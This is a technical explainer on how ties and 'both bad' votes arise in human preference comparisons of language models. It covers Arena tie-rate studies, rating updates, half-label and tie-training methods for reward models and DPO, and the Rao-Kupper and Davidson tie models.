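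"Both bad" answers could also train a model directly. *KTO* (2024) describes a method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so one "both bad" answer could supply two undesirable examples. The paper's experiments instead used ordinary preference data and treated every chosen response as desirable, which is wrong whenever a rater had to pick the less bad of two unusable responses.

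In *RSI Arena*, the AI agents received the human votes on their models, including the "both bad" votes, along with the questions and responses. They then had three days to improve the models, and eight of the ten narrowed the gap to the reference. The agents also had more computing time and could use other data. Huang and colleagues don't separate the effect of the "both bad" votes from the effects of everything else the agents received.

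For ordinary DPO, the evidence on pairs of poor responses is mixed. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of pairs with similar score gaps. Training on pairs whose better response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs whose better response scored 6 or less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found little difference between training on 2,000 high-scoring pairs and 2,000 low-scoring pairs. The high-scoring set did slightly better with one base model and slightly worse with another. However, the two responses in each pair had identical scores, so neither set contained much information about which response was better. Neither experiment used human "both bad" votes.

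Leaving "both bad" pairs out of DPO training is therefore reasonable, as long as the developer saves them for later use. If someone writes an acceptable response to one of the prompts, pairing it with each of the two rejected responses gives two new preference pairs with a clear winner, on a prompt the models couldn't handle.

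## Finding out why raters answer "tie"

A designer can't tell from a high tie rate alone what needs fixing, because several unrelated causes produce the same number:

- The responses are close in quality. Two versions of one model write almost the same cover letter.
- The prompt leaves little room for a difference. Any current model can name the capital of Australia.
- Raters can't apply the criterion. The form asks which medical answer is safer, and none of the raters has medical training.
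- Some raters overuse the button, to save effort or because they have a high tie threshold.

Collecting more votes helps if the responses are close, but it wastes money if two careless raters produced most of the ties.

### Close models or easy prompts?

Two analyses of human votes from Chatbot Arena point to different causes. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee studied 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. A pair's preference margin is the stronger model's share of decisive votes minus 50%, so a 60% share gives a margin of 0.10. The median tie rate was 21.1% for pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less, against 11.4% overall. Across all 34 pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

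*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no such link. Its three datasets contain 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 AI search agents and 30,000 on 17 models that can read images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each named no winner, and the paper calls all of these draws. For the text models, the team grouped votes by the gap between the two models' ratings and calculated a risk ratio for each group, where 1 means draws are as likely as usual. The ratio stayed close to 1 until the largest tenth of the gaps, where it was still between 0.89 and 0.96.

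Prompts made more difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the prompts from 3,000 text votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale of 0 to 5. The risk ratio for a draw was 1.37 for prompts graded 0 for difficulty and 1.35 for those graded 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective prompts produced fewer draws than usual, and the grades in between made no significant difference. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good.

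Part of the conflict comes from what each study counts as a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports ties and "both bad" votes separately. Of almost 1.8 million Arena votes, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both bad". The total, 35.7%, is in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues give. Tang and colleagues' paper describes a form with a single draw option and never mentions "both bad", so its draws almost certainly include those votes.

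Lee's tie rate probably leaves out "both bad" votes. Lee doesn't name the data release, but it is probably the 33,000 conversations that LMSYS, the group that first ran the site, collected from April to June 2023. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counts 29.4% of that release as tied. The release labels ties and "both bad" votes separately (*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, 2026), and in May 2023 about 19.4% of all votes on the site were "both bad". Subtracting that from 29.4% leaves 10%, close to Lee's 11.4%. Anyone comparing a new tie rate with a published one should first check whether each includes "both bad" votes, since rates for this one site run from 11% to 40%.

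Pooling the two answers probably also hides part of the effect of easy prompts, because models rarely fail on them. Suppose only 5% of votes on very easy prompts are "both bad". If draws rise by a factor of 1.37, from 35.7% to 49%, ordinary ties must make up 44% of the votes on these prompts, more than twice their usual share.

The studies also cover different ranges of closeness. Most of Lee's pairs were mismatched: in the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes, and only six of the 34 pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less. *Chatbot Arena* explains that the site concentrates votes on models of similar strength, so many of the votes in the other study probably came from small rating gaps. Small gaps should barely affect the tie rate. In a model of ties that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two models' chances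 of winning. If equally strong models tie 20% of the time, the model predicts:

| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Rating gap in Elo points | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 64% | 100 | 19% |
| 82% | 263 | 16% |
| 95% | 512 | 10% |

A dataset with mostly small gaps would therefore show an almost flat tie rate, and one with many mismatches would show a clear correlation, even if voters behaved the same way in both.

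Another difference is that Lee averaged the votes on each model pair, while Tang and colleagues analyzed single votes. Almost every vote on one of Lee's pairs is about a different prompt, so averaging removes most of the variation between prompts and makes the link between closeness and ties easier to see. For example, if half of all votes are on close pairs that tie 21% of the time and half are on distant pairs that tie 11% of the time, the correlation between closeness and ties across single votes is only 0.14. But this difference in method can't explain Tang and colleagues' flat risk ratios, because a risk ratio also compares averages. In the same example, ties would be 1.9 times as likely on close pairs as on distant ones, and Tang and colleagues would have seen that.

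The measures of closeness differ too. Lee used each pair's own decisive votes, whereas an overall rating comes from a model's results against all its opponents. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows that ratings can mislead for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models imply 60.3%. Errors of this size would weaken a link between ties and rating gaps but wouldn't remove it.

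Similar wording may help explain both results. In 1.8 million Arena votes, with "both bad" apparently counted as a tie, Bakshi and colleagues found a tie rate of 44% between versions of the same model, 43% between different sizes of one generation, and 35% between unrelated models. Most of this difference remained when they compared pairs with equally close scores. Pairs of models that worded their answers more alike also tied more, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. These are only correlations, though, and pairs that write alike may also receive different prompts than other pairs do. Easy questions with one right answer probably lead to more ties too, since most models will answer them in much the same words.

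Related models can tie often even when one is better than the other. When voters did pick a winner between two versions of a model, their votes were more one-sided than expected from the models' ratings. Based on the ratings, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. A developer checking whether a new version is an improvement should therefore look at the decisive votes before concluding from a high tie rate that nothing has changed.

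Pooled answers and a narrower range of gaps make the two studies compatible, but they don't explain why Lee's tie rates fall from 21% to 11%, a steeper drop than Davidson's model predicts for such gaps. The 21% comes from only six pairs, so chance may have played a part. The studies also cover different generations of models, if Lee's data are from 2023. The best test would be to run both analyses on the same votes, with "both bad" kept separate. LMArena (2025) has released 140,000 votes that make this possible, because they record the two answers separately and include prompt categories.

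### What ties do to ratings and vote counts

Tang and colleagues also tested whether ties improve ratings. Many rating systems derive from Elo, which comes from chess. After each vote, Elo compares the result with what the ratings predicted:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, and K sets how much the ratings change after each comparison. If A has 1100 points and B has 1000, A's expected score is 0.64. With K = 32, a draw moves 4.5 points from A to B. This is reasonable if the draw is evidence that the models are equally good, but not if they tied because the question was easy enough for both to answer correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is.

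The team went through each dataset in chronological order and predicted every vote from the current ratings before updating them. It predicted a draw whenever the two expected scores were close enough. The team ran one version of the test in which draws changed the ratings as usual and another in which they didn't, and it predicted draws in both.

Ignoring draws produced an average relative gain in accuracy of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of the Bradley–Terry model, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. On the search data, for instance, the Bradley–Terry version went from 46.3% to 47.3% correct. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes. The team had also chosen the cut-off for predicting a draw while ratings were being updated on draws, which should have favoured updating on draws.

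This is good evidence that the usual update for a draw is too large. It is weaker evidence that ties contain no information about closeness, because the experiment only compared a full update with none. A smaller update for ordinary ties, and none for "both bad", might predict better than either.

Lee examined a different cost of ties, the number of votes needed to show that one model is better. To detect a real difference 90% of the time at the usual 5% significance level,

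votes needed ≈ 2.63 / margin²

Lee compared three ways to count ties, and reported the margin that a tenth of the model pairs fell below:

| Treatment of ties | Margin | Votes needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Count each as half a win for both models | 0.105 | 300 |
| Count all of them against one model | 0.093 | 385 |

These numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because the formula gives 149, 239 and 304 votes for the same margins, and the paper elsewhere puts the margin without ties at 0.082.

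The table also makes half wins look more expensive than they are. If the tie rate is t, counting ties as half wins multiplies the margin by 1 − t. With 21% ties, 0.133 becomes 0.105. But half wins also vary less than wins and losses, which the formula ignores. Allowing for this gives

answers needed ≈ 2.63 / ((1 − t) × margin²) = 188

An analyst who drops the ties needs 149 decisive votes and has to collect 188 answers to get them, as many as an analyst who keeps the ties.

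Showing that a model is better when it wins only 55% of decisive votes takes about 1,050 such votes, which means collecting about 1,330 answers if 21% are ties. Lee therefore warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as proof that two models are equal. Lee also suggests estimating the winning margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. But with 50 votes, the win rate has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so a pilot of this size can identify only large differences.

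### A procedure for finding the cause

The first step is to separate ties from "both bad" and "can't judge", if the form had separate buttons for them. That isn't possible in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026). Its annotators compared two images with a prompt and had only one answer, "tie/no clear preference", for images that were "similarly valid or similarly invalid".

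A reported "tie" may also be a split vote rather than an answer that raters chose, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a benchmark built on human judgments of similarity, uses the word for pairs on which the annotators divided evenly. By this definition, 76 of the 161 pairs with two annotations were ties (47%), compared with only three of the 75 pairs with 11 or more annotations (4%). Two people split evenly whenever they disagree, so this kind of tie rate depends heavily on how many people judged each pair.

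The next step is to compare tie rates by prompt type. A person or an AI model can grade each prompt for difficulty and for whether it has one right answer, preferably without seeing the votes. The same grader should label every prompt. When LMArena switched to a stricter AI model for labelling prompts, the share labelled as "instruction following" fell sharply, largely because of the switch.

The next step is to compare model pairs within each prompt type, because a pair that happened to receive more easy questions will have more ties even if the models differ greatly in quality. Bakshi and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by reweighting votes so that related and unrelated models had the same mix of prompts.

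Asking raters for a separate answer on each criterion, for a sample of pairs, can show where the ties come from. If raters tie on 12% of pairs for accuracy, 15% for tone and 58% for safety, either the responses are equally safe or the raters can't judge safety. Adding a plainly dangerous instruction to one response in some pairs can show which. If raters still answer "tie", either the criterion needs a better definition or the task needs different raters. A checklist can also make a criterion easier to judge. Annotators in the image study had instructions to check objects, counts, colours and positions, which are easier to judge than a general match with the prompt.

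Researchers can compare raters by giving them the same pairs or assigning pairs at random. With 50 answers and a 30% tie rate, the margin of error for one rater is 13 percentage points, so a rater who answers "tie" 40% of the time may be no different from the rest. A few prolific raters can still supply a large share of the answers. In the Arena data for models that didn't change, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

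Control pairs show how raters behave when the designer knows the answer. Two kinds are useful:

- Equal pairs contain the same response in different words. Like the identical samples in taste tests, they show how often raters name a winner when there is nothing to choose between.
- Flawed pairs contain a good response and a copy with a serious error. They show how often raters answer "tie" when one response is clearly better.

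A rater who always answers "tie" gets every equal pair right, so a designer needs unequal pairs too. For the equal pairs, two responses from the same model are easier to produce than a response and a reworded copy. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the MultiPref dataset compares six models in all 21 combinations, including each model with itself, about 500 times per combination. In a same-model pair, one response can still be better, but neither side should win more often overall.

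Finally, collect repeat labels. The repeats that separate noise from lasting disagreement in forced-choice data can also show whether ties come from the pairs or from the raters. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen rater answers "tie" on a given pair. If one rater has answered "tie", then

chance that another rater also does = average of p² / average of p

If every pair is equally likely to get a tie, then when one rater answers "tie", the chance that a second rater does the same on that pair equals the overall tie rate. A much higher chance means that some pairs are more likely to get ties than others. If the same rater often repeats a tie but other raters don't answer "tie" on that pair, the ties are more likely to come from that rater's habits.

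AI ratings can help a designer decide which pairs to repeat. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for text and audio, found that people agreed more when AI ratings separated the two responses. The paper suggests using fewer raters for those prompts and more for the others. A designer who does this should also repeat a random sample, because repeating only the hard pairs will make the whole batch look harder than it is.

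The results point to different causes and remedies:

| Cause | Where ties are common | Ties on flawed pairs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close responses | Certain model pairs, on most prompt types | Few | More votes, or more varied responses |
| Easy prompts | Certain prompt types, for most model pairs | Few | Harder prompts, or accept the ties |
| Unusable criterion | One criterion, for most raters | Many, if the flaw concerns that criterion | A clearer definition, or expert raters |
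| Overused button | A few raters, on everything | Many from those raters | Talk to them and relabel their pairs |

### Two batches with the same tie rate

In this invented example, two batches each have 400 pairs and ten raters. Five randomly assigned raters judge each pair, which gives 2,000 answers per batch, 200 from each rater. Half of the prompts are simple factual questions and half are open-ended requests. Each batch has 600 ties, or 30% of its answers. These counts exclude the control pairs and repeats.

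| Tie rate | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 30% | 30% |
| Factual prompts | 50% | 30% |
| Open-ended prompts | 10% | 30% |
| Closely matched models | 31% | 30% |
| Mismatched models | 29% | 30% |
| The two raters with the most ties | 34% | 80% |
| The other eight raters | 29% | 17.5% |
| Equal pairs | 60% | 62% |
| Flawed pairs | 4% | 18% |
| Another rater, after a first tie on the same pair | 70% | 28% |
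| The same rater, after a first tie on the same pair | 70% | 51% |

In Batch 1, the ties come from the factual prompts. The raters nearly always notice a serious error. They have similar tie rates and tie on the same pairs. A quarter of the pairs get a tie 90% of the time and the rest get one 10% of the time, so the formula gives 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%.

The remedy depends on what the batch is for. If the aim is to find which model is better, the designer should replace many of the factual questions with harder ones. If the prompts are a fair sample of what users ask, the ties are a real result, because users would often be equally happy with either model on simple questions. Telling the raters to avoid ties would mostly add guesses. Dropping the ties would distort the batch. Because 500 of the 600 ties are on factual prompts, the share of answers on those prompts would fall from 50% to 36%.

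In Batch 2, the tie rate doesn't depend on the prompt type or the choice of models, but two raters account for 320 of the 600 ties. They answered "tie" on 70% of the flawed pairs, compared with 5% for the other eight raters. When one rater answers "tie" on a pair, other raters are no more likely than usual to do the same, but the same rater often repeats the answer. Harder prompts wouldn't help, because these two raters would probably tie on them as well.

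The designer should first ask both raters what they thought "tie" meant. If they used it whenever they were unsure, clearer instructions or a "can't judge" button could be enough. Other raters should then rejudge all 400 of the pair's assignments, including those on which the pair named a winner, since someone who misses serious errors may also pick the wrong winner. If the new answers resemble those of the other eight raters, the tie rate will fall to about 17.5%.

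The equal pairs gave similar results in both batches. Raters named a winner on about 40% of them, so some of the decisive votes on the real pairs are probably guesses too. Fixing the problems with the prompts in Batch 1 or the two raters in Batch 2 won't remove those guesses.

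## Discarding ties or training on them as half labels

A developer with tied pairs can give them a training target or, as is common, leave them out of training. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators graded each winner as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". As Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta treated the two strongest grades as the same and discarded the rest. In 2025, NVIDIA left the A = B pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference out of reward model training. The evidence for 2026 is weaker. In *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya say their impression is that some companies collect ties and then exclude them.

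Dropping ties lets a developer keep the standard loss, which requires a winner for every pair. It can also make the labels more reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 forced-choice pairs, a perfect reward model matches 78% of all the labels but 90% of those on the 700 clear pairs. Chen and colleagues found that plain DPO performed worse when the training data included tied pairs labeled as wins.

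Discarding ties raises the cost of each usable label. A developer who pays for 1,000 labels and uses 700 pays 43% more for each. The remaining data also lack pairs whose differences are too small to matter, such as two good answers that differ only in length and deserve the same score. The model will still score such answers differently, based on whatever it learned from the pairs with a clear winner.

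### The half label

A half label keeps the tied pair and sets its target to 0.5. Let z be the target, with 1 for a win for A, 0 for a win for B and 0.5 for a tie. The loss for one pair is

loss = −z × log P(A beats B) − (1 − z) × log P(B beats A)

Christiano and colleagues used this target for ties in 2017. Let m be the score of A minus the score of B. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss as m changes, is

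gradient = P(A beats B) − z = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) − z

Training moves the score difference m in the direction that lowers the loss, so a positive gradient decreases m. When the two scores are equal, P(A beats B) is 0.5 and a half label has zero gradient, so the pair changes nothing. Otherwise the half label moves m toward zero, whichever response has the higher score.

| Margin m | Gradient if A won | Gradient for a tie |
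|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

The gradient from a win shrinks as the model scores the winner further above the loser, while the gradient from a tie grows as the two scores move apart. Half labels therefore mostly affect tied pairs that the model scores far apart.

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, and the rater answered "tie". The margin is 1, and the gradient of the half-label loss with respect to the margin is 0.23. If training could change the scores directly, with a step size of 1, A would fall to 1.27 and B would rise to 0.73. The margin would shrink to 0.54 and the loss would fall from 0.81 to 0.73. Had the rater chosen A, the same step size would have widened the margin to 1.54. Real training changes the model's parameters, so the scores of other responses move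 too. In DPO the calculation is the same, with the margin defined by the language model's probabilities.

Some training code requires every pair to have a winner. A developer can enter each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner, and give both copies half the usual weight, which produces exactly the half-label loss. Entering the pair once with a randomly chosen winner gives the same gradient on average but adds noise. At a margin of 1, the gradient is −0.27 if the higher-scoring response is picked and 0.73 if the other is. The average is 0.23, so the margin still tends to shrink.

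### When 0.5 is the right target

According to Liu and colleagues, such labels are valid as long as the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that would call A better. If that share is 80%, a forced-choice form meets the condition with 80% wins for A and 20% for B. A form with a tie button meets it with 60% wins for A and 40% ties, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Individual raters can be wrong if their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in England where 787 people's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the actual weight.

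Two experiments described earlier test how well the condition holds, if forced-choice results are taken as the population's preferences. Half labels gave the leading option a smaller share than forced choice did, by 2 percentage points in the dot comparison and 6 in the kidney experiment, so they made the two options look closer than they were. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the kidney data would learn a margin of 1.2 from the half labels and 1.6 from the forced choices.

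The condition also helps decide which answers should get a half label. "Can't judge" answers shouldn't get one, because they give no evidence that people would split evenly on the pair. "Both bad" answers are also risky, because one unacceptable response may be clearly worse than the other.

For scales with more steps, Liu and colleagues suggest defining each answer as a number. The instructions would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer that response, and training would use 0.75 as the target. This gives vague words a precise meaning, but raters must now predict what other people would say, which they may do badly. A project that needs each rater's own preference would no longer be collecting it.

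If the condition holds, the average loss is the same with and without a tie option, because the loss is linear in the label. With unlimited data, both kinds of labels would lead to the same reward model. With limited data, ties help by reducing random variation in the labels. In the 80% example, the variance is 0.16 for forced-choice labels and 0.06 for labels with ties.

Liu and colleagues prove that labels with more levels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The proof also covers DPO. Because it only concerns this limit, a particular model may not improve when trained on labels with more levels.

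### How many ties to include

The experiments in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* used labels generated from a large reward model, so none of the ties came from human annotators. The researchers converted the model's scores for a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs into probabilities, then drew labels at random so that the condition held by design. Every pair had a winner under two-level labels, while three-level labels also allowed ties.

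Two small reward models were trained on each kind of label. On RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs differ from the training pairs, training with ties raised the Llama model's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% and the Gemma model's from 82.4% to 85.8%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain was at most 0.3 points. A five-level scale added another 0.8 points on RewardBench for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma, so most of the benefit came from allowing ties.

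A second experiment varied the share of ties but always used 32,768 pairs:

| Share of tied pairs | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

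Training on ties alone fails because a model can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every response the same score. With tie shares between 25% and 75%, accuracy on the original dataset rose by about 0.5 to 2 points, but results on RewardBench varied without a clear pattern, so the best share is unclear.

Liu and colleagues show that ties can replace many decisive labels with little loss in performance. Models trained on 50% ties did about as well as those trained on none, despite having only half as many decisive labels. A developer who already has the ties must instead choose between using them and discarding them, which leaves a smaller dataset. Liu and colleagues expect the smaller dataset to do worse, but their experiment did not test this.

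Ties also made the models less overconfident. Gemma's loss, measured against the large reward model's probabilities, was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. Predicting 50% for every pair would give 0.69, so the model trained without ties was far too confident in some wrong predictions, even though it usually picked the right winner.

Liu and colleagues prefer half labels to models that predict the chance of a tie, because half labels need no extra parameter and a reward model only has to score responses. This argument is reasonable when a developer needs only the scores.

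### Why ties can correct a bias

In the earlier example of 300 near-tie pairs, raters' habit of picking the longer response gave it an advantage of 0.85 in the reward model. Suppose the developer adds 300 tied pairs with the same differences in length and a target of 0.5. The average target for the longer response falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and its advantage falls to log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A target of 0.5 for responses of equal quality but different length trains the model to ignore length.

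In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a method they call tie training. They construct pairs of equal quality that differ in spurious features, pick the winners at random, and mix these pairs with ordinary preference pairs, leaving the DPO loss unchanged. In their experiments, a program makes the ties, and no rater judges them.

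Their theory assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and that margins stay small. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mix, D the average squared difference in a spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and T the same average within ties. If D and T are the same for every spurious feature, tie training reduces the overall weight on these features to at most

αD / (αD + (1 − α)T)

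of what it was without ties. The formula gives these upper limits:

| Share of ties | Ties differ as much as ordinary pairs (T = D) | Ties differ more (T = 5D) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |

Ties between a long response and a short one are therefore much more useful than ties between two responses of similar length. Simulations with linear models matched the formula and showed that ties brought the weights on quality closer to what the model would have learned from quality alone. The tied responses didn't have to be exactly equal in quality, as long as their differences in quality were small compared with their spurious differences.

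In the main language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, learned from 5,000 pairs of invented hotels to pick the one that suited a traveller better. The right answer depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, almost always favoured the better hotel in training. The researchers then tested the model on hotels where these details were unrelated to quality, and on hotels where they favoured the worse one.

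| Training data | Details favour the better hotel | Details unrelated to quality | Details favour the worse hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties, details follow quality | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties, details differ sharply at random | 92% | 83% | 87% |

In the last row, each tie gave one randomly chosen hotel the best irrelevant details and the other the worst. When such ties made up 10% of the data, or about 556 pairs, accuracy on the hardest test rose by 11.4 points, about half the 22.3-point gain when they made up 50%.

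Models trained with ties saw more data, which might explain some of the improvement. The LessWrong post argues against this explanation. The two kinds of ties in the table added the same amount of data but gave different results. The neural networks also stayed at about 25% accuracy with up to 128,000 ordinary pairs, but reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of a large enough dataset.

A developer could instead collect pairs in which the shorter response is better. These correct a length bias faster than ties do. If the bias gives the longer response a margin of 1, a win for the shorter response has a gradient of 0.73, compared with 0.23 for a tie. But the gradient from a win doesn't fall to zero when the bias is gone, as it does for a tie, so too many of these pairs would teach the model to penalize length. Ties can also correct biases toward features that nobody has identified,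 as long as the two responses differ in them.

*Style-Debiased DPO* uses one-sided labels calibrated to cancel the bias in the ordinary pairs. According to the paper, random labels need fewer assumptions than one-sided labels, but they dilute the effect of that bias without removing it.

### Selecting the most useful ties

Constructed ties take computing time to train on, and some have no effect because the model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore choose which ties to use:

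1. Train a model on ordinary preference pairs only.
2. Copy winning responses and change a known spurious feature in each copy, so that the original and the copy form a tie.
3. Score both responses in every tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.
4. Pick a random winner for each of these ties, then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

A large margin makes the tie's pull stronger. It also suggests that the two responses differ in features on which the model relies heavily. If the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

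|m| × tanh(|m| / 2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1.

The team also derived a more exact rule that estimates how each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features. It can detect ties that would increase this reliance, but it needs much more computation. In most tests the simple margin rule did about as well.

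Moya and colleagues tried the margin rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses always won, and in training it usually contained more blue diamond emojis. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without the emojis. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when the spurious features favoured the wrong answer:

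| Ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel test was 30.5%. The margin rule needed 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat 750 randomly selected ties. It also beat random selection on Qwen3-4B, a larger model from a different developer, although the team ran that test only once.

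A model could do well on this test by learning the opposite bias, such as a preference for fewer emojis. The team checked for this with pairs in which the spurious features were unrelated to quality. With 500 ties, the margin rule scored 92.9% on hotels and 81.3% on emojis, compared with 85.7% and 77.5% for random selection. The gains therefore didn't come only from reversing the bias.

Correcting the bias can reduce accuracy on data like the training set, where the spurious feature helps predict the winner. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on such data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% for emojis but stayed at about 98% for hotels.

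When there are many ties, training a model on them after it has finished preference training is less effective than training a new model with them. On the hotel test with all 2,000 ties, continued training reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a new model. Continued training improved the model's accuracy, but the model still gave different scores to hotels that differed only in irrelevant details.

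### Using ties from human raters

In all these experiments on correcting bias, a program made the ties and controlled what differed between the two responses. The LessWrong post suggests two other sources of ties but reports no experiments on either. One is the ties that annotators already give. The other is asking a model to change a response "in lots of ways without changing its quality", then having human or AI annotators check the result.

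Another method, RRM, constructs ties without knowledge of the spurious features. It takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt. But these responses differ in content as well as style, so the theory behind tie training doesn't cover them.

Unlike constructed ties, human ties can reflect raters' mistakes and biases. If a rater misses an invented statistic and answers "tie", a half label teaches the model that the invention doesn't matter. A rater who is drawn to long responses may answer "tie" when the shorter one is slightly better. A target of 0.5 then still favours the longer response, though less than a vote for it would.

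In a reply on LessWrong, one of the post's authors agrees that tie training can't correct errors shared by the most careful judges available. It can still reduce a model's reliance on features that impress a hasty judge, if careful judges identify the ties. For example, a developer could have experts confirm a sample of ties from ordinary raters.

A large margin on a constructed tie shows that the model relies on something irrelevant, but on a human tie it may reflect a real difference that the rater missed. The margin rule therefore needs extra care with human ties, and a second rater should check those with the largest margins before they enter training.

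A developer can test whether human ties help by training one model without them and another with them as half labels. The test set should include pairs in which the better response is the shorter or plainer one, because ordinary held-out accuracy could fail to show the benefit. In the first hotel experiment, that accuracy was 92% both without ties and with the most useful ties.

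## Statistical models that give ties a probability

A half label trains a reward model to give two responses similar scores, but the model still can't predict how often raters will answer "tie". The Bradley–Terry model needs a third outcome to do that. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) add it in different ways, each with one extra parameter that sets how common ties are.

An invented example shows how the statistical models differ. Raters compare two responses or two language models, A and B, 100 times and cast 45 votes for A, 25 for B and 30 ties. A and B have scores a and b, and d = a − b.

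### Rao and Kupper: a threshold

In Rao and Kupper's model, the difference that a rater perceives varies around d from one comparison to the next. The rater picks A if it is above η, picks B if it is below −η, and answers "tie" in between, so η is the tie threshold. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that also underlies the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − η)))

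P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + η))

and a tie has the remaining probability. With η = 0 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Fitting the example takes two logarithms. The log odds that A wins, as opposed to losing or tying, are d − η, and the log odds that B wins are −d − η:

d − η = log(45 / 55) = −0.201

−d − η = log(25 / 75) = −1.099

Solving these gives d = 0.449 and η = 0.650. A response therefore needs a score lead of 0.65 to win half of its comparisons outright. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, writes the tie parameter as θ = exp(η), which is 1.92 here. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1), or 31%.

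The formulas in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, by Frick and colleagues, extend this model. Their λ is Rao and Kupper's θ, and the imaginary "bad" competitor adds the extra 1 to the denominator.

### Davidson: a geometric mean

Davidson's model keeps the odds between a win for A and a win for B at exp(d), exactly as in Bradley–Terry. It then makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

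P(tie) = ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

The three probabilities must add up to 1. Since P(B wins) is exp(−d) times P(A wins), a little algebra gives

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b) / 2))

P(tie) = ν × exp((a + b) / 2) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b) / 2))

In the example, d = log(45 / 25) = 0.588. The geometric mean of 0.45 and 0.25 is 0.335, so ν = 0.30 / 0.335 = 0.894. Chen and colleagues, who built both models into DPO, write 2ν where Davidson wrote ν, so their ν is 0.447. Anyone reusing a published value should check which form it uses.

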